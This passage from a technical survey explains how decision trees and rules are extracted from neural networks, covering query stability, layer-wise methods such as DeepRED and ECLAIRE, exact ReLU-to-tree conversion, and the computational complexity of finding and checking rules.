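Two runs on the same network draw different random queries, so they can produce different trees. If two questions are almost equally good, a few queries may determine which one is chosen. That choice affects which cases reach every later question, so a different choice at the top can change the whole tree.

Bastani and colleagues measured this on a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, but the issue is the same for a network. They extracted ten trees and counted how often corresponding nodes tested the same feature against the same threshold. With 2,000 queries per split, 52% of nodes matched, and with 20,000, 67% did. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%.

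They also proved that, barring exact ties, the extracted tree converges to the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build with unlimited queries. The theorem guarantees stability but not fidelity, because even the tree built with unlimited queries may match the network poorly.

How many queries does a stable tree need? Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, calculate this separately for each split. Their method invents inputs by making small random changes to real ones, which keeps them close to the data. It compares the best question so far with each rival and estimates the probability that a fresh set of queries would reverse the order. If these probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit, it draws more queries and tests again. For a single rival, the number required is roughly

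n > 2z²σ²/d²,

where d is the gap between the two questions' scores, σ measures how much the difference varies from query to query, and z depends on the acceptable risk of a reversal. With a 10% risk, z is 1.28. If σ is 0.5, a gap of 0.01 requires about 8,200 queries and a gap of 0.001 about 820,000.

In a simulation with only five features, Zhou and colleagues extracted 100 trees from one forest. They had to allow up to a million queries per node before all 100 trees had the same structure. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases on average, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million barely changed that. Many different trees can therefore be about equally faithful, so a high fidelity score is not evidence that another run would give the same tree.

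They also applied the method to a depression questionnaire with 88 questions and 836 respondents. Even with up to 500,000 queries per split, the most common tree structure appeared in only 86 of 100 runs. TREPAN's minimum is only 1,000 cases, so chance probably determined many of the closer choices in its trees.

Zhou and colleagues point out that this is not always a problem. If a lender uses the tree itself to make decisions, the tree explains those decisions correctly even if its structure is partly accidental. But if the lender keeps the network and reads the tree to understand it, the lender can learn little about the network from a question that appears in one run and disappears in the next.

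More queries remove only the randomness that comes from querying. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) extends the test to other readable models, such as ordered lists of rules, and separates this randomness from uncertainty about the original model. A different sample of past loans would have produced a different network and perhaps a different tree, however many queries the method made. Only more training data can reduce this uncertainty about the network.

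### Recent work on choosing queries

A vendor may charge for each query or limit their number. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) study how many labels an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal tree for n data points. They make no assumption about where the labels come from, so a network could supply them. The number of labels grows only as a power of the logarithm of n if the data form a regular grid and no path tests the same feature twice. They show that both conditions are essential. The second rules out, for example, a path that tests whether income is above 20,000 and later whether it is above 30,000.

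The result is mainly of theoretical interest for extraction. For trees of depth d, the bound includes the factor (ln n)^(2d+2). With a million points and a depth of four, that factor alone is about 250 billion, far more than the million queries needed to label every point.

Much stronger results are possible when the hidden model is itself a tree. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) represents all the trees consistent with the answers so far as a logical formula, and chooses the next query using an estimate of how many remain. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) exploits services that return a counterfactual with each answer, meaning a similar input that would have received a different decision. Each counterfactual shows where a boundary lies, and with enough of them the attack can rebuild a tree or forest exactly. This guarantee requires every boundary to be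 a threshold on one feature, so it does not carry over to networks, whose boundaries can slant or curve.

Another option is to get more information from each answer. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) trains copies of a model on each query's distance from the decision boundary, with a sign showing which side the query is on, instead of a yes or no. In tests that used neural networks as the copies, this helped most with small and medium numbers of queries.

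Researchers have also begun to use language models to answer the queries. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) gets individual rules from a language model and uses a statistical method to arrange them into a tree, because asking for a complete tree often gives unstable results. The rules can be wrong if the model lacks information about the subject.

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) grows a tree from situations that arise while a language model supervises a running system, rather than from invented inputs. The tree starts with shallow rules and adds a question only when a new answer from the model contradicts the rule that covers the case. A rule can replace the model only after the model's answers have confirmed it in more than one episode. If the model's answers keep contradicting a rule, the cases it covers go back to the model.

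## Can rules be extracted layer by layer from deep networks?

Methods that only query a network cannot use what its hidden layers compute. If a hidden unit already responds to a useful combination of inputs, a tree grown from queries has to find that combination again, while layer-by-layer methods look for it in the unit's activations.

### One hidden layer

Sato and Tsukimoto introduced the basic procedure in 2001 with CRED, for networks with a single hidden layer. CRED uses C4.5 to choose activation thresholds, sometimes several for the same unit, whereas SUBSET and MofN assume that a unit is either on or off.

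CRED would first run the training applicants through the lender's two-layer network and record the network's decision and both hidden activations for each applicant. The first unit's activation is 0.12 or 0.88, depending on income. The second's is either at most 0.12 or at least 0.88. A tree that predicts the decision from these activations yields one rule for approval, which requires both activations to be above a threshold such as 0.5.

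CRED then grows another tree for each of the two conditions in that rule, this time from the inputs. The first condition holds when income is steady. The second holds along three paths:

- a home and a clean record
- a home, a poor record and no large debts
- no home, a clean record and no large debts

Finally, CRED substitutes these descriptions into the approval rule. This gives three rules, which match the three approving paths in the lender's own tree.

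### Why merging multiplies the rules

DeepRED, which Zilke and colleagues presented in 2016, repeats the procedure for every hidden layer. It starts with a tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. For each threshold in that tree, it grows another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the threshold is met, and so on down to the inputs. It handles each class separately and reuses a tree when the same threshold recurs. It leaves out hidden units that no tree uses.

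Merging comes next, and it can greatly increase the number of rules. Suppose a rule for the output has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and each of those conditions can be met by any of four rules, each with two conditions on the layer below. Because all three conditions must hold together, merging has to combine every way of meeting the first with every way of meeting the second and the third, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules with up to six conditions each. If each of those conditions is then replaced by four rules one layer further down, each of the 64 rules becomes up to 4⁶ = 4,096 rules, for a total of up to 262,144.

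Many of these combinations are impossible, such as a rule that requires an income both above 50,000 and below 40,000. DeepRED deletes them, along with redundant conditions, after each merge, and Zilke reports that this drastically reduces memory use. In the worst case, however, the number of rules still grows exponentially.

### How DeepRED performed

Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks, varying the size of the trees, the amount of training data and the number of inputs they removed beforehand. In 65 of the runs (46%), DeepRED exceeded the limit of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. All 54 runs that exceeded the memory limit did so during merging.

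The hardest network distinguished one handwritten digit from the rest in MNIST, a standard image collection, and had 784 inputs, one for each pixel. Only 4 of 21 runs finished, all after a pruning step had removed inputs that made little difference to the network's accuracy. One run without pruning produced 275,104 rules, but measuring their fidelity took longer than the time allowed. One of the four finished runs reached a fidelity of about 94% with 120,426 conditions. As a baseline, Zilke trained C4.5 on the network's outputs for the training images, ignoring the hidden layers, and reached about the same fidelity with eight conditions.

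DeepRED did far better on a problem that defeats ordinary tree learners. The network had eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and answered yes if an odd number of them were 1. This is the eight-input version of XOR ("exclusive or"), which for two inputs is true when exactly one of them is. C4.5 splits the data on the single input that best separates the answers, but here no single input carries any information about the answer, and neither do any seven together. The baseline never did better than chance on unseen input combinations. DeepRED recovered the function exactly from 150 of the 256 possible combinations.

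DeepRED could do this because the network computes the answer in stages. The early layers work out XOR for pairs of inputs, and later layers combine the results. To describe one pair, DeepRED needs only the four combinations of those two inputs, whatever the other inputs are. For a four-input version, four of the 16 possible examples are enough, because 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 contain every combination of the first pair and every combination of the second.

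This result has two limits. Zilke built the network by hand, because training one to solve the problem is difficult, so its layers divided the problem ideally, which a trained network's layers may not do. The exact answer is also hard to read. It takes at least 128 ordinary rules, each with eight conditions, although "an odd number of inputs are 1" describes the function completely.

In tests on networks trained for two artificial problems, DeepRED did better than the baseline on one and worse on the other. The first problem involved comparisons between features, such as whether the third was larger than the fourth, which a tree can only approximate with many thresholds. DeepRED reached a fidelity of about 93% with four rules and 12 conditions, while a comparable baseline run reached about 92% with 35 rules and 265 conditions. However, DeepRED's four rules left out two of the five features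 and missed the one original rule that compared continuous features with each other. The second problem was easy to express as a tree, and the baseline was more faithful and more compact. Zilke and colleagues could not say why using the hidden layers had made the result worse.

### Replacing whole premises

REM-D, which Shams and colleagues developed for medical data, is a more efficient version of DeepRED. It uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5, and saves memory by substituting each set of rules immediately after extracting it. But it still replaces one condition at a time, so its running time, like DeepRED's, is exponential in the worst case.

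Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication by replacing a rule's whole premise, meaning everything between "if" and "then". Their method, ECLAIRE, works as follows:

1. For each hidden layer, it grows a C5.0 tree that predicts the network's final answer from that layer's activations, and turns the tree into rules.
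2. It takes the premise of each rule and marks every training example "true" or "false", depending on whether the whole premise holds for it.
3. It grows a second tree that predicts this mark from the inputs.
4. Each path to "true" in the second tree becomes a final rule, with the answer of the original rule.

The final rule set pools the rules from all the layers, with a majority vote where they overlap and a default answer.

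In the example with three conditions, DeepRED had to combine three sets of four rules into 64 rules. ECLAIRE grows one tree for the three conditions together, and that tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples. The numbers of rules are therefore added instead of multiplied, so if two premises in a layer lead to 10 and 15 final rules, they contribute 25 in total.

The running time is at most proportional to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the size of the largest layer. Doubling the depth at most doubles the time, but doubling the number of examples can multiply it by eight. The method translates each layer's rules directly into rules about the inputs, without passing through the layers between. Approximation errors therefore do not build up from one layer to the next, and a computer can process several layers at once.

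ECLAIRE did much better than the earlier methods. One test, MB-ER, was to predict from the activity of 1,000 genes whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors. REM-D produced 1,573 rules on average and DeepRED 4,141, and both agreed with the network on 92.3% of cases. ECLAIRE agreed on 94.7% with 48 rules.

ECLAIRE's results were also more stable than REM-D's. On a version of XOR, REM-D averaged 3,337 rules across five divisions of the data, with a standard deviation of 6,281, while ECLAIRE averaged 87, with a standard deviation of 16. Shams and colleagues had suspected that differently initialised networks vary in how interpretable their hidden layers are. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead attribute the variation to the merging. A slightly different sample can change a tree considerably, and merging multiplies these differences as it does the rules. ECLAIRE's much smaller variation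 supports their explanation, though they did not test it separately.

### Comparison with a tree that ignores the hidden layers

For a user, the more important comparison is with a much simpler method, PedC5.0, which trains C5.0 on the original inputs and the network's answers. It does not even generate extra queries. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran both methods on the same networks:

| | PedC5.0 fidelity | PedC5.0 rules | PedC5.0 seconds | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | ECLAIRE seconds |
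|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53% | 1 | 0.2 | 91.4% | 87 | 4 |
| MB-ER | 93.0% | 22 | 21 | 94.7% | 48 | 61 |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 58 | 3 | 87.4% | 396 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1% | 151 | 87 | 94.6% | 1,485 | 2,931 |
| Letters | 60.3% | 468 | 5 | 55.7% | 1,219 | 473 |

MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle-physics problems with about 19,000 and 130,000 examples. Letters involves identifying which of 26 capital letters an image shows from 16 measurements of the image. The researchers chose each method's pruning setting by how well the rules did on the test data. This makes all the scores somewhat optimistic, so differences of half a point mean little.

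Except on XOR, ECLAIRE gains at most two percentage points over PedC5.0. On MiniBooNE, it gains half a point but produces almost ten times as many rules and takes 34 times as long. Using half of the training examples cuts the time and the number of rules by about half, with a loss of less than 0.5 points, but that is as much as ECLAIRE gained over PedC5.0. The vote also makes a large rule set harder to follow, because a reader has to find all the rules that apply to a case and count them.

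On letters, ECLAIRE did worse than the simpler method. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because there are so many classes. A rule for a single letter may hold for only a few training examples, so the second tree has to learn from a handful of "true" labels among thousands of "false" ones. When they let ECLAIRE treat the inputs as another layer, its fidelity rose to 64.7%, above PedC5.0's.

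Replacing the tree learner C5.0 with CART made a much bigger difference on this problem, raising the simple method's fidelity by about 25 points, from 60.3% to 85.2%. Using the hidden layers added less than four points. ECLAIRE with CART reached 85.3%, or 88.8% with the inputs as an additional layer, but needed 3,706 and 4,800 rules respectively, compared with 1,093 for the simple method.

### What the XOR result shows

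XOR is the only test in the table where using the hidden layers made a large difference. Each example had ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer was yes if exactly one of the first two was above one half, so the other eight were irrelevant. PedC5.0 found no useful question and gave every example the same answer. ECLAIRE's rules relied almost entirely on the first two numbers, while many of the rules from REM-D and DeepRED also used irrelevant ones.

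Later results suggest that this comparison put trees at an unusual disadvantage. In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) trained a tree from Weka, a widely used machine-learning package, on data generated in the same way, and it was correct on 84.4% of cases. In the 2021 tests, C5.0 trained on the true answers was correct on 52.6%. One possible reason for the gap is that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a C5.0 option called winnowing, which discards features that look unhelpful before the tree grows. On XOR, even the two relevant features look unhelpful individually.

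The advantage of hidden layers is clearer with one more relevant feature. When Trieu and Son made the answer depend on whether an odd number of the first three features were above 0.5, the Weka tree's accuracy dropped to 52.3%, about chance. Rules extracted from a network's hidden layer were up to 83.4% accurate. Unlike Zilke's network, this one had learned the combination from data.

Together, these tests indicate that using hidden activations helps most when the answer depends on a combination of inputs that are uninformative separately, and the network has learned to represent that combination. A tree learner that starts from the inputs has no good basis for choosing its first split, whereas the activations already represent the combination. If individual inputs are informative, as they seem to be in the medical and physics data, a tree trained on the network's answers performs nearly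 as well with fewer rules. This simpler method is also quick to try first, taking a minute and a half on MiniBooNE, the largest data set.

### Leaving the layers unmerged

Trieu and Son's own method, published in January 2026, avoids the explosion by not merging the rules from different layers. Like DeepRED, it works backward from the output and describes each threshold in terms of the previous layer. It then keeps the rules for all the layers as a logic program, in a language called answer set programming. For a new case, a solver works out which conditions hold in the first hidden layer, then in the next, and so on to the answer. The program grows in proportion to the size of the network.

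Trieu and Son illustrate this with a small network for two-input XOR, which has hidden layers of four and two units. The method describes it in six rules:

- The answer is no if the first unit in layer 2 has an activation of at most −0.372.
- Otherwise, the answer is yes.
- That activation is at most −0.372 if the second unit in layer 1 is at or below 0.223.
- It is also at most −0.372 if the second unit in layer 1 is above 0.746.
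- The unit in layer 1 is at or below 0.223 if both inputs are 0.
- It is above 0.746 if both inputs are 1.

A reader can follow the reasoning from the inputs to the answer and see that only one unit in each layer matters. But the intermediate conditions have no meaning outside the network, unlike the named concepts in a KBANN network. Trieu and Son acknowledge that a long program may be hard to inspect by eye, and recommend analyzing it by computer. In the problem with three relevant features, for example, they counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules and found that only a few of the 128 mattered much. They then trained a network with ten hidden units, which was about as accurate as the original (92.1% compared with 91.9%).

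On XOR, Trieu and Son's rules were right on up to 94% of cases, compared with the 91.8% that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported for ECLAIRE. However, Trieu and Son's networks had one hidden layer, while the earlier one had three. When they ran ECLAIRE on one of their own networks, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% across five divisions of the data, so it may be less stable than the 2021 results suggest. Their results are less informative about fidelity, because they calculate it by comparing the accuracy of the rules with that of the network, rather than comparing the answers case by case. They tested the method only on the two artificial problems, using networks with a single hidden layer, so its performance on deep networks with real data remains unknown.

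### Fewer rules with weighted sums

In *Bern2Edge*, Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller rule set than ECLAIRE's on MAGIC. Their main aim is to run networks on small, low-power chips. They first compress the original network by distillation, which means training a smaller "student" network to reproduce its outputs. The student's hidden units use Bernstein polynomials as activation functions, whose shape training can adjust.

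The method derives rule conditions from these curves by dividing the curve of each unit in the first hidden layer at its peaks, valleys and changes of curvature, and at evenly spaced points. Each segment corresponds to a range of the unit's weighted sum, so a condition might be "income minus half of debts is between 20,000 and 30,000". The method combines these conditions into candidate rules, finds the most common class among the training examples that match each one, and selects a small set of rules that covers as many examples as possible. A small CART tree handles the cases that no rule covers. The first layer's sums come directly from the inputs, so the method does not have to merge deeper layers.

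On MAGIC, this gave 44 rules with an average of 1.9 conditions, compared with ECLAIRE's 396 rules with an average of 3.8. Accuracy was almost the same, at 84.4% and 84.6%. These counts make the 44 rules look easier to read than they are, because each condition can involve three features with different weights. If a feature is counted each time it appears, the 44 rules contain up to about 250 features and ECLAIRE's contain about 1,500. Gamal El-Din and colleagues leave PedC5.0 out of their comparison, although it had produced 58 rules on the same data in 2021, with about 210 single-feature conditions and an accuracy of 82.8%.

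The reported fidelities are harder to compare. *Bern2Edge* gives 91.8% for its own rules and 89.4% for ECLAIRE's, but the 89.4% is ECLAIRE's result on a different data set, and its result on MAGIC was 87.4%. The 91.8% also appears to measure agreement with the student rather than with the original network. A student trained without distillation gave a similarly compact set of 46 rules and the same 91.8%. The compactness therefore comes mainly from the student's design, and a lender that needs to explain a network already in use would still have to check the rules against that network.

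## Does a small faithful tree always exist, and can it be found?

Most of the extracted models described so far only approximate their networks. A ReLU network always has an exact tree if the tree's questions can be oblique, meaning that they test a weighted sum of several features. That tree may be far too large to read, and even when a small one exists, finding it can be hard.

### How a ReLU network becomes a tree

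Suppose a lender receives two credit scores for each applicant from different agencies, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1. A small network flags the application for review if the scores differ by more than 0.5. It has two hidden units, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), and answers "yes" if h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5.

As long as the same ReLU units stay on, meaning that their sums are positive, the network is a single linear formula. If x1 is larger, only h1 is on and the total is x1 − x2. If x2 is larger, only h2 is on and the total is x2 − x1. The following tree gives the same answers:

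- Is x1 greater than x2?
  - If so, is x1 − x2 greater than 0.5? Answer "yes" if it is and "no" if it isn't.
  - If not, is x2 − x1 greater than 0.5? Answer "yes" if it is and "no" if it isn't.

This tree has four leaves and gives the same output as the network for every possible pair of scores. No finite tree that tests one score at a time could do this, because the network's boundaries are diagonal.

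The same procedure works for any ReLU network. The tree tests whether each hidden unit's sum is positive, one unit at a time, starting with the first layer. At later layers, the previous results determine which earlier units are on, so simple algebra turns the new unit's sum into a weighted sum of the original inputs. Each leaf then holds a linear formula for the output, and a yes-or-no classifier needs one more test to compare that output with the threshold. Some tests are unnecessary. In the example, the result for h1 already determines what h2 contributes.

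Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass published an algorithm for this conversion in 2020. Aytekin generalised the idea in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) to cover convolutional networks, common in image recognition, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues give a fuller derivation, including details such as bias terms that they say earlier work sometimes left out. For smooth activation functions such as the logistic, the conversion has to approximate the curve with straight pieces, so it is not exact, and every extra piece adds a branch to each question about that unit.

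### Counting the leaves

An activation pattern records which hidden units are on for a given input. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, where the network follows a single formula. With n hidden units there are at most 2ⁿ patterns, so ten units allow up to 1,024.

Geometry often makes the true number smaller. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first at most once and adds at most two more regions, the third adds at most three, and so on. Ten lines therefore make at most 1 + 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 56 regions. In general, one layer of n units on d inputs has at most

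C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from n. This saves little when there are many inputs. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is 2ⁿ again.

Adding layers raises the limit on the number of regions sharply. A second-layer unit's input is a different linear function in each region of the first layer, so the unit's boundary can bend where it crosses between regions. Ten units in the second layer can cut each of the 56 regions into as many as 56 pieces, which gives a limit of 3,136. For five layers of ten units, the limit is about 551 million, compared with 1,276 for the same 50 units in a single layer. A trained network may have far fewer regions than these limits allow.

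### Building only the branches that data reach

RENTT, the algorithm of Monke and colleagues, avoids building the full tree. It runs a set of examples through the network, records their activation patterns, and creates only the branches that at least one example follows. They tested it on two simple formulas and several standard data sets:

| Problem | Hidden units | Examples | Nodes in the tree |
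|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one input | 8 + 4 | – | 39 |
| Weighted sum of three inputs | 8 + 4 | – | 48 |
| Wine quality | 8 + 4 | 178 | 68 |
| Iris species | 8 + 4 | 150 | 114 |
| California house prices | 8 + 4 | 20,640 | 159 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 + 4 | 768 | 169 |
| Car evaluation | 8 + 4 | 1,728 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 64 + 32 | 581,012 | 7,638,684 |

The last network has 96 hidden units, which allow up to about 8 × 10²⁸ patterns, so skipping unused branches greatly reduces the computation. Monke and colleagues estimate that RENTT could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, while the 2020 algorithm would take about 10⁴⁹ years. RENTT would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory to do this.

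In these tests, the trees reproduced the networks' outputs up to rounding error. But "equivalent" applies only to the cases used to build the tree. If a new applicant produces a pattern that none of the earlier ones did, the tree has no branch for it. The software can add the missing branch only if the lender has kept the original network. Monke and colleagues included patterns from both the training and the test data, so the matching test scores do not measure how often new applicants would lack a branch. Removing only the impossible patterns would make the tree exact for every input, but would take much more time and memory.

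### Why an exact tree can still be unreadable

The forest tree has about 13 nodes for every example in the data. A case may go through up to 96 tests before reaching a leaf, and each test uses a weighted combination of up to 54 features, so explaining one decision could involve more than 5,000 weights. Monke and colleagues accept that such trees are too complex to understand directly.

Even the small trees are larger than the problems require. To compute the absolute value of a number, a tree needs to ask only whether the number is negative, but the exact tree has 39 nodes. A weighted sum requires no questions, but its tree has 48 nodes. Both networks were extremely accurate, so the extra nodes mostly reproduce how the networks divide up the calculation, along with tiny errors that would not matter to a reader.

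Exact conversion is more useful for explaining individual cases. The leaf a case reaches contains the formula the network applies to that case, and multiplying each weight by its feature's value gives that feature's contribution to the output. Monke and colleagues use these contributions to check popular methods of estimating feature importance, and often find large disagreements. The tree also records how many examples reach each region, which can show where the network had little training data. But each formula applies only inside its own region, so it may not predict the output if the applicant's income were slightly higher.

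### Exact rules for categorical data

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) avoids the problem of missing branches for ReLU networks whose input features each have a fixed list of possible values. Its rules give the network's answer on every possible input. The paper illustrates the method with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big).

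Their method describes each hidden unit by a list of conditions, each paired with a formula for the unit's output when the condition holds. In the example, both hidden units output 1 if the tomato is red and either medium or big, and 0 otherwise. The network classifies a tomato as ripe if the two outputs add up to at least 1. This gives two rules for ripe tomatoes, "red and medium" and "red and big".

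In a deeper network, combining the units' lists multiplies the conditions, as merging does in DeepRED. Ten units with five conditions each allow 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost ten million. Lal and Mithal reduce the work by listing the features in the same order in every rule. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and sorting the lists makes such pairs quick to find. However, a rule about the last feature must also include values for all the earlier features, even irrelevant ones.

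### When no small tree exists

Some networks have no small faithful tree of the ordinary kind, which tests one feature per question. An example is a network that answers "yes" if an odd number of its inputs are 1, a function DeepRED recovered for eight inputs. With 20 inputs, a leaf can do better than chance only if the path to it checks all 20, and such a leaf covers a single combination of input values. A tree with 1,000 leaves can therefore be right on at most 50.05% of all possible combinations.

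A ReLU network needs only 20 hidden units for the same function. Each unit counts the ones in the input and applies a different threshold, and the output layer combines the results into a zigzag that is 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones. Only 21 activation patterns can occur, one for each count from 0 to 20, so the exact tree with oblique questions needs only 21 leaves. Its questions are M-of-N conditions such as "are at least 3 of the 20 inputs 1?". Whether a small tree exists therefore depends on which kinds of questions are allowed.

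### Why finding and checking are hard

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would also give polynomial-time methods for many other problems, including deciding whether a logical formula can ever be true. Assuming that P and NP differ, a proof of NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast in every case, but many individual cases may still be easy.

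Finding the smallest exact tree is hard because a fast method for doing so would also quickly decide whether any logical formula can be true. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn any formula quickly into a ReLU network that answers "yes" when the formula is true and "no" otherwise. The smallest tree for that network is a single leaf marked "no" exactly when the formula can never be true. Golea reached an early result of this kind in 1996, on the difficulty of extracting minimal rules.

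The earlier result that checking a proposed rule is hard rests on a similar argument. The proof in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* turns a formula into a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if the formula can be true. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the formula can never be true. Even rules that only give a range for each feature are therefore hard to check. However, a false rule has a short disproof. Given which units are on and which conditions hold, linear programming can quickly find an input that breaks the rule. The hardness result and the short disproofs together make the problem co-NP-complete.

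The same work shows that it is also co-NP-hard to decide whether any ReLU network could obey all the rules in a set, or whether the rules determine the output for every input. Another theorem shows that when a network's output is a number, no finite set of if-then rules can determine that output for every input unless it is constant. A rule's conclusion can only limit the output to certain values, so a small change to the network in a region where its output slopes would still satisfy every rule. The theorem does not rule out exact rules for yes-or-no answers, or trees whose leaves hold formulas.

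### Which questions a tree makes easier

Barceló and colleagues compare models by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. All the features are yes-or-no facts. In the lender's case, the questions are these:

- What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision?
- What is the smallest set of an applicant's facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are?
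- Does a given set of facts guarantee it?
- If only some facts are known, how many of the possible applicants would the lender approve?

| Question | Tree | Single unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest guarantee | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a guarantee | polynomial time | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
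| Counting approvals | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a correct "yes" answer to one is quick to check. Complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

Finding the fewest changes that would reverse a decision is easy with a tree, because a program can examine every leaf. Suppose a lender's tree refuses a homeowner with a steady income, a poor repayment record and large debts. The tree has three approving leaves. The applicant would reach the first if only the repayment record were different, the second if only the debts were different, and the third if three facts were different, so one change is enough. A network has no leaves to examine, and every known method has to search through a huge number of combinations in the worst case.

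Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees the output is NP-complete even for a tree, but for a single unit it is enough to take the most influential facts first. Barceló and colleagues also find evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain. Under a standard type of assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest input change that alters the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

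Even after exact conversion, an answer can take a long time if the tree has millions of nodes, because "polynomial time" is relative to the size of the tree. The results apply only to trees that test one yes-or-no feature at a time, and do not carry over to the oblique trees that RENTT produces. Barceló and colleagues also warn that computational difficulty is only a stand-in for how well a person can understand a model.

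### Finding a small tree with queries

Suppose a network does compute a small tree, and the only problem is to find it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) shows that this may take little data. If an exact conversion is possible for every network in a class, a number of inputs proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough to get an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 1% and a probability of 95%, that is on the order of 300 inputs. The difficulty is the computing time, which the theorem does not limit.

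Querying the network works well if its answer depends on only a few features. The method starts with two inputs that get different answers, then changes one to match the other on half of the features where they differ. The new input's answer must differ from that of at least one of the original two, so the method repeats the step with that pair, which differs on about half as many features. With 1,000 features, about ten steps find one that matters. After finding all k relevant features, the method can query the network on each of their 2ᵏ combinations.

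A small tree can use different features in each branch, so this approach may not be enough. Boix-Adserà cites a 2023 proof that finding a tree as small as the hidden one is NP-hard for methods that can only query the network. If all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally likely, the best known method runs in almost polynomial time. For arbitrary data, the fastest method with a guarantee learns from random examples in time d^O(log s), where d is the number of features and s is the size of the hidden tree. The tree it returns may be much larger than the hidden one. TREPAN and similar methods are fast because they choose one question at a time and are not guaranteed to find the smallest tree.

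### Looking for the tree inside the network

Boix-Adserà avoids this difficulty by using the hidden units. The key assumption, a version of the linear representation hypothesis, is that for each partial path in the hidden tree, some weighted sum of the network's hidden activations equals 1 when all the path's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The weights must also not be too large. A partial path starts at the root and may stop before reaching a leaf. In the lender's tree, one such path is "steady income and owns a home".

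The algorithm's first phase trains a linear probe for each single condition, fitting a weighted sum of the hidden activations to predict whether the condition holds. It keeps the conditions that a probe with small weights can predict, extends each by one more condition, and tests the longer combinations in the same way. The second phase uses dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems first and reuses the results, to assemble the surviving combinations into the tree that agrees with the network most often.

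The search stays manageable because a network can represent only a limited number of combinations in this way. Boix-Adserà proves that the number of surviving combinations of k conditions is at most

2^(3k+4) × τ² × (average squared size of the activations),

where τ is the limit on the size of the weights. This limit does not grow with the number of features, whereas the number of possible combinations grows roughly as its kth power.

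Under this assumption, the algorithm finds, with high probability, a tree that is no larger than the hidden one and agrees with the network as closely as required. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features, the number of hidden units, the size of the tree, the size of the weights and activations, and 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. The 2^r factor matters little for a balanced tree, which has about 2^r leaves anyway, but it greatly increases the running time for a deep tree with few leaves. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time does not include this factor.

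The assumption requires the network to represent the steps of a small tree, as well as give the tree's answers. The lender's two-layer network gives the same answers as a tree with seven leaves, but its second hidden unit depends only on how many of three conditions hold (a home, a clean record, no large debts). Among applicants with steady incomes and no large debts, a homeowner with a poor record and a renter with a clean one produce identical hidden activations. Home ownership therefore cannot be computed from the activations, and the theorem does not apply.

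Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks that had learned random trees with 100 yes-or-no features. In practice, the first phase kept only a fixed number of the best combinations at each length. For trees of depth four, keeping 200 was enough to reproduce all five trees, and the search tested fewer than 0.2% of the possible combinations. For depth five, keeping 1,000 reproduced four of the five trees, and the fifth agreed on 97% of inputs. Keeping only ten lowered the agreement at depth five to between 69% and 81%. These results support the assumption for networks trained on data that came from small trees, but networks trained on medical or lending records may not compute small trees.

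### Extending the idea to repeated calculations

Repeating a simple rule can produce a calculation that no small tree can express. For example, suppose a program must decide from a map of towns and roads whether two given towns are connected directly or through one other town. It can mark the first town, then update every town's mark twice, each time by checking the neighbouring towns' marks. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, prove that although a simple tree can express the update rule, no tree of polynomial size can express the whole calculation.

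They therefore keep the repeated rounds as a fixed structure and extract only the update rule as a tree. The extracted model is a graph neural network, in which each point on a map or graph repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. They adapt Boix-Adserà's assumption to require that the original network's activations linearly represent the result of running all the rounds with a single partial path as the update rule.

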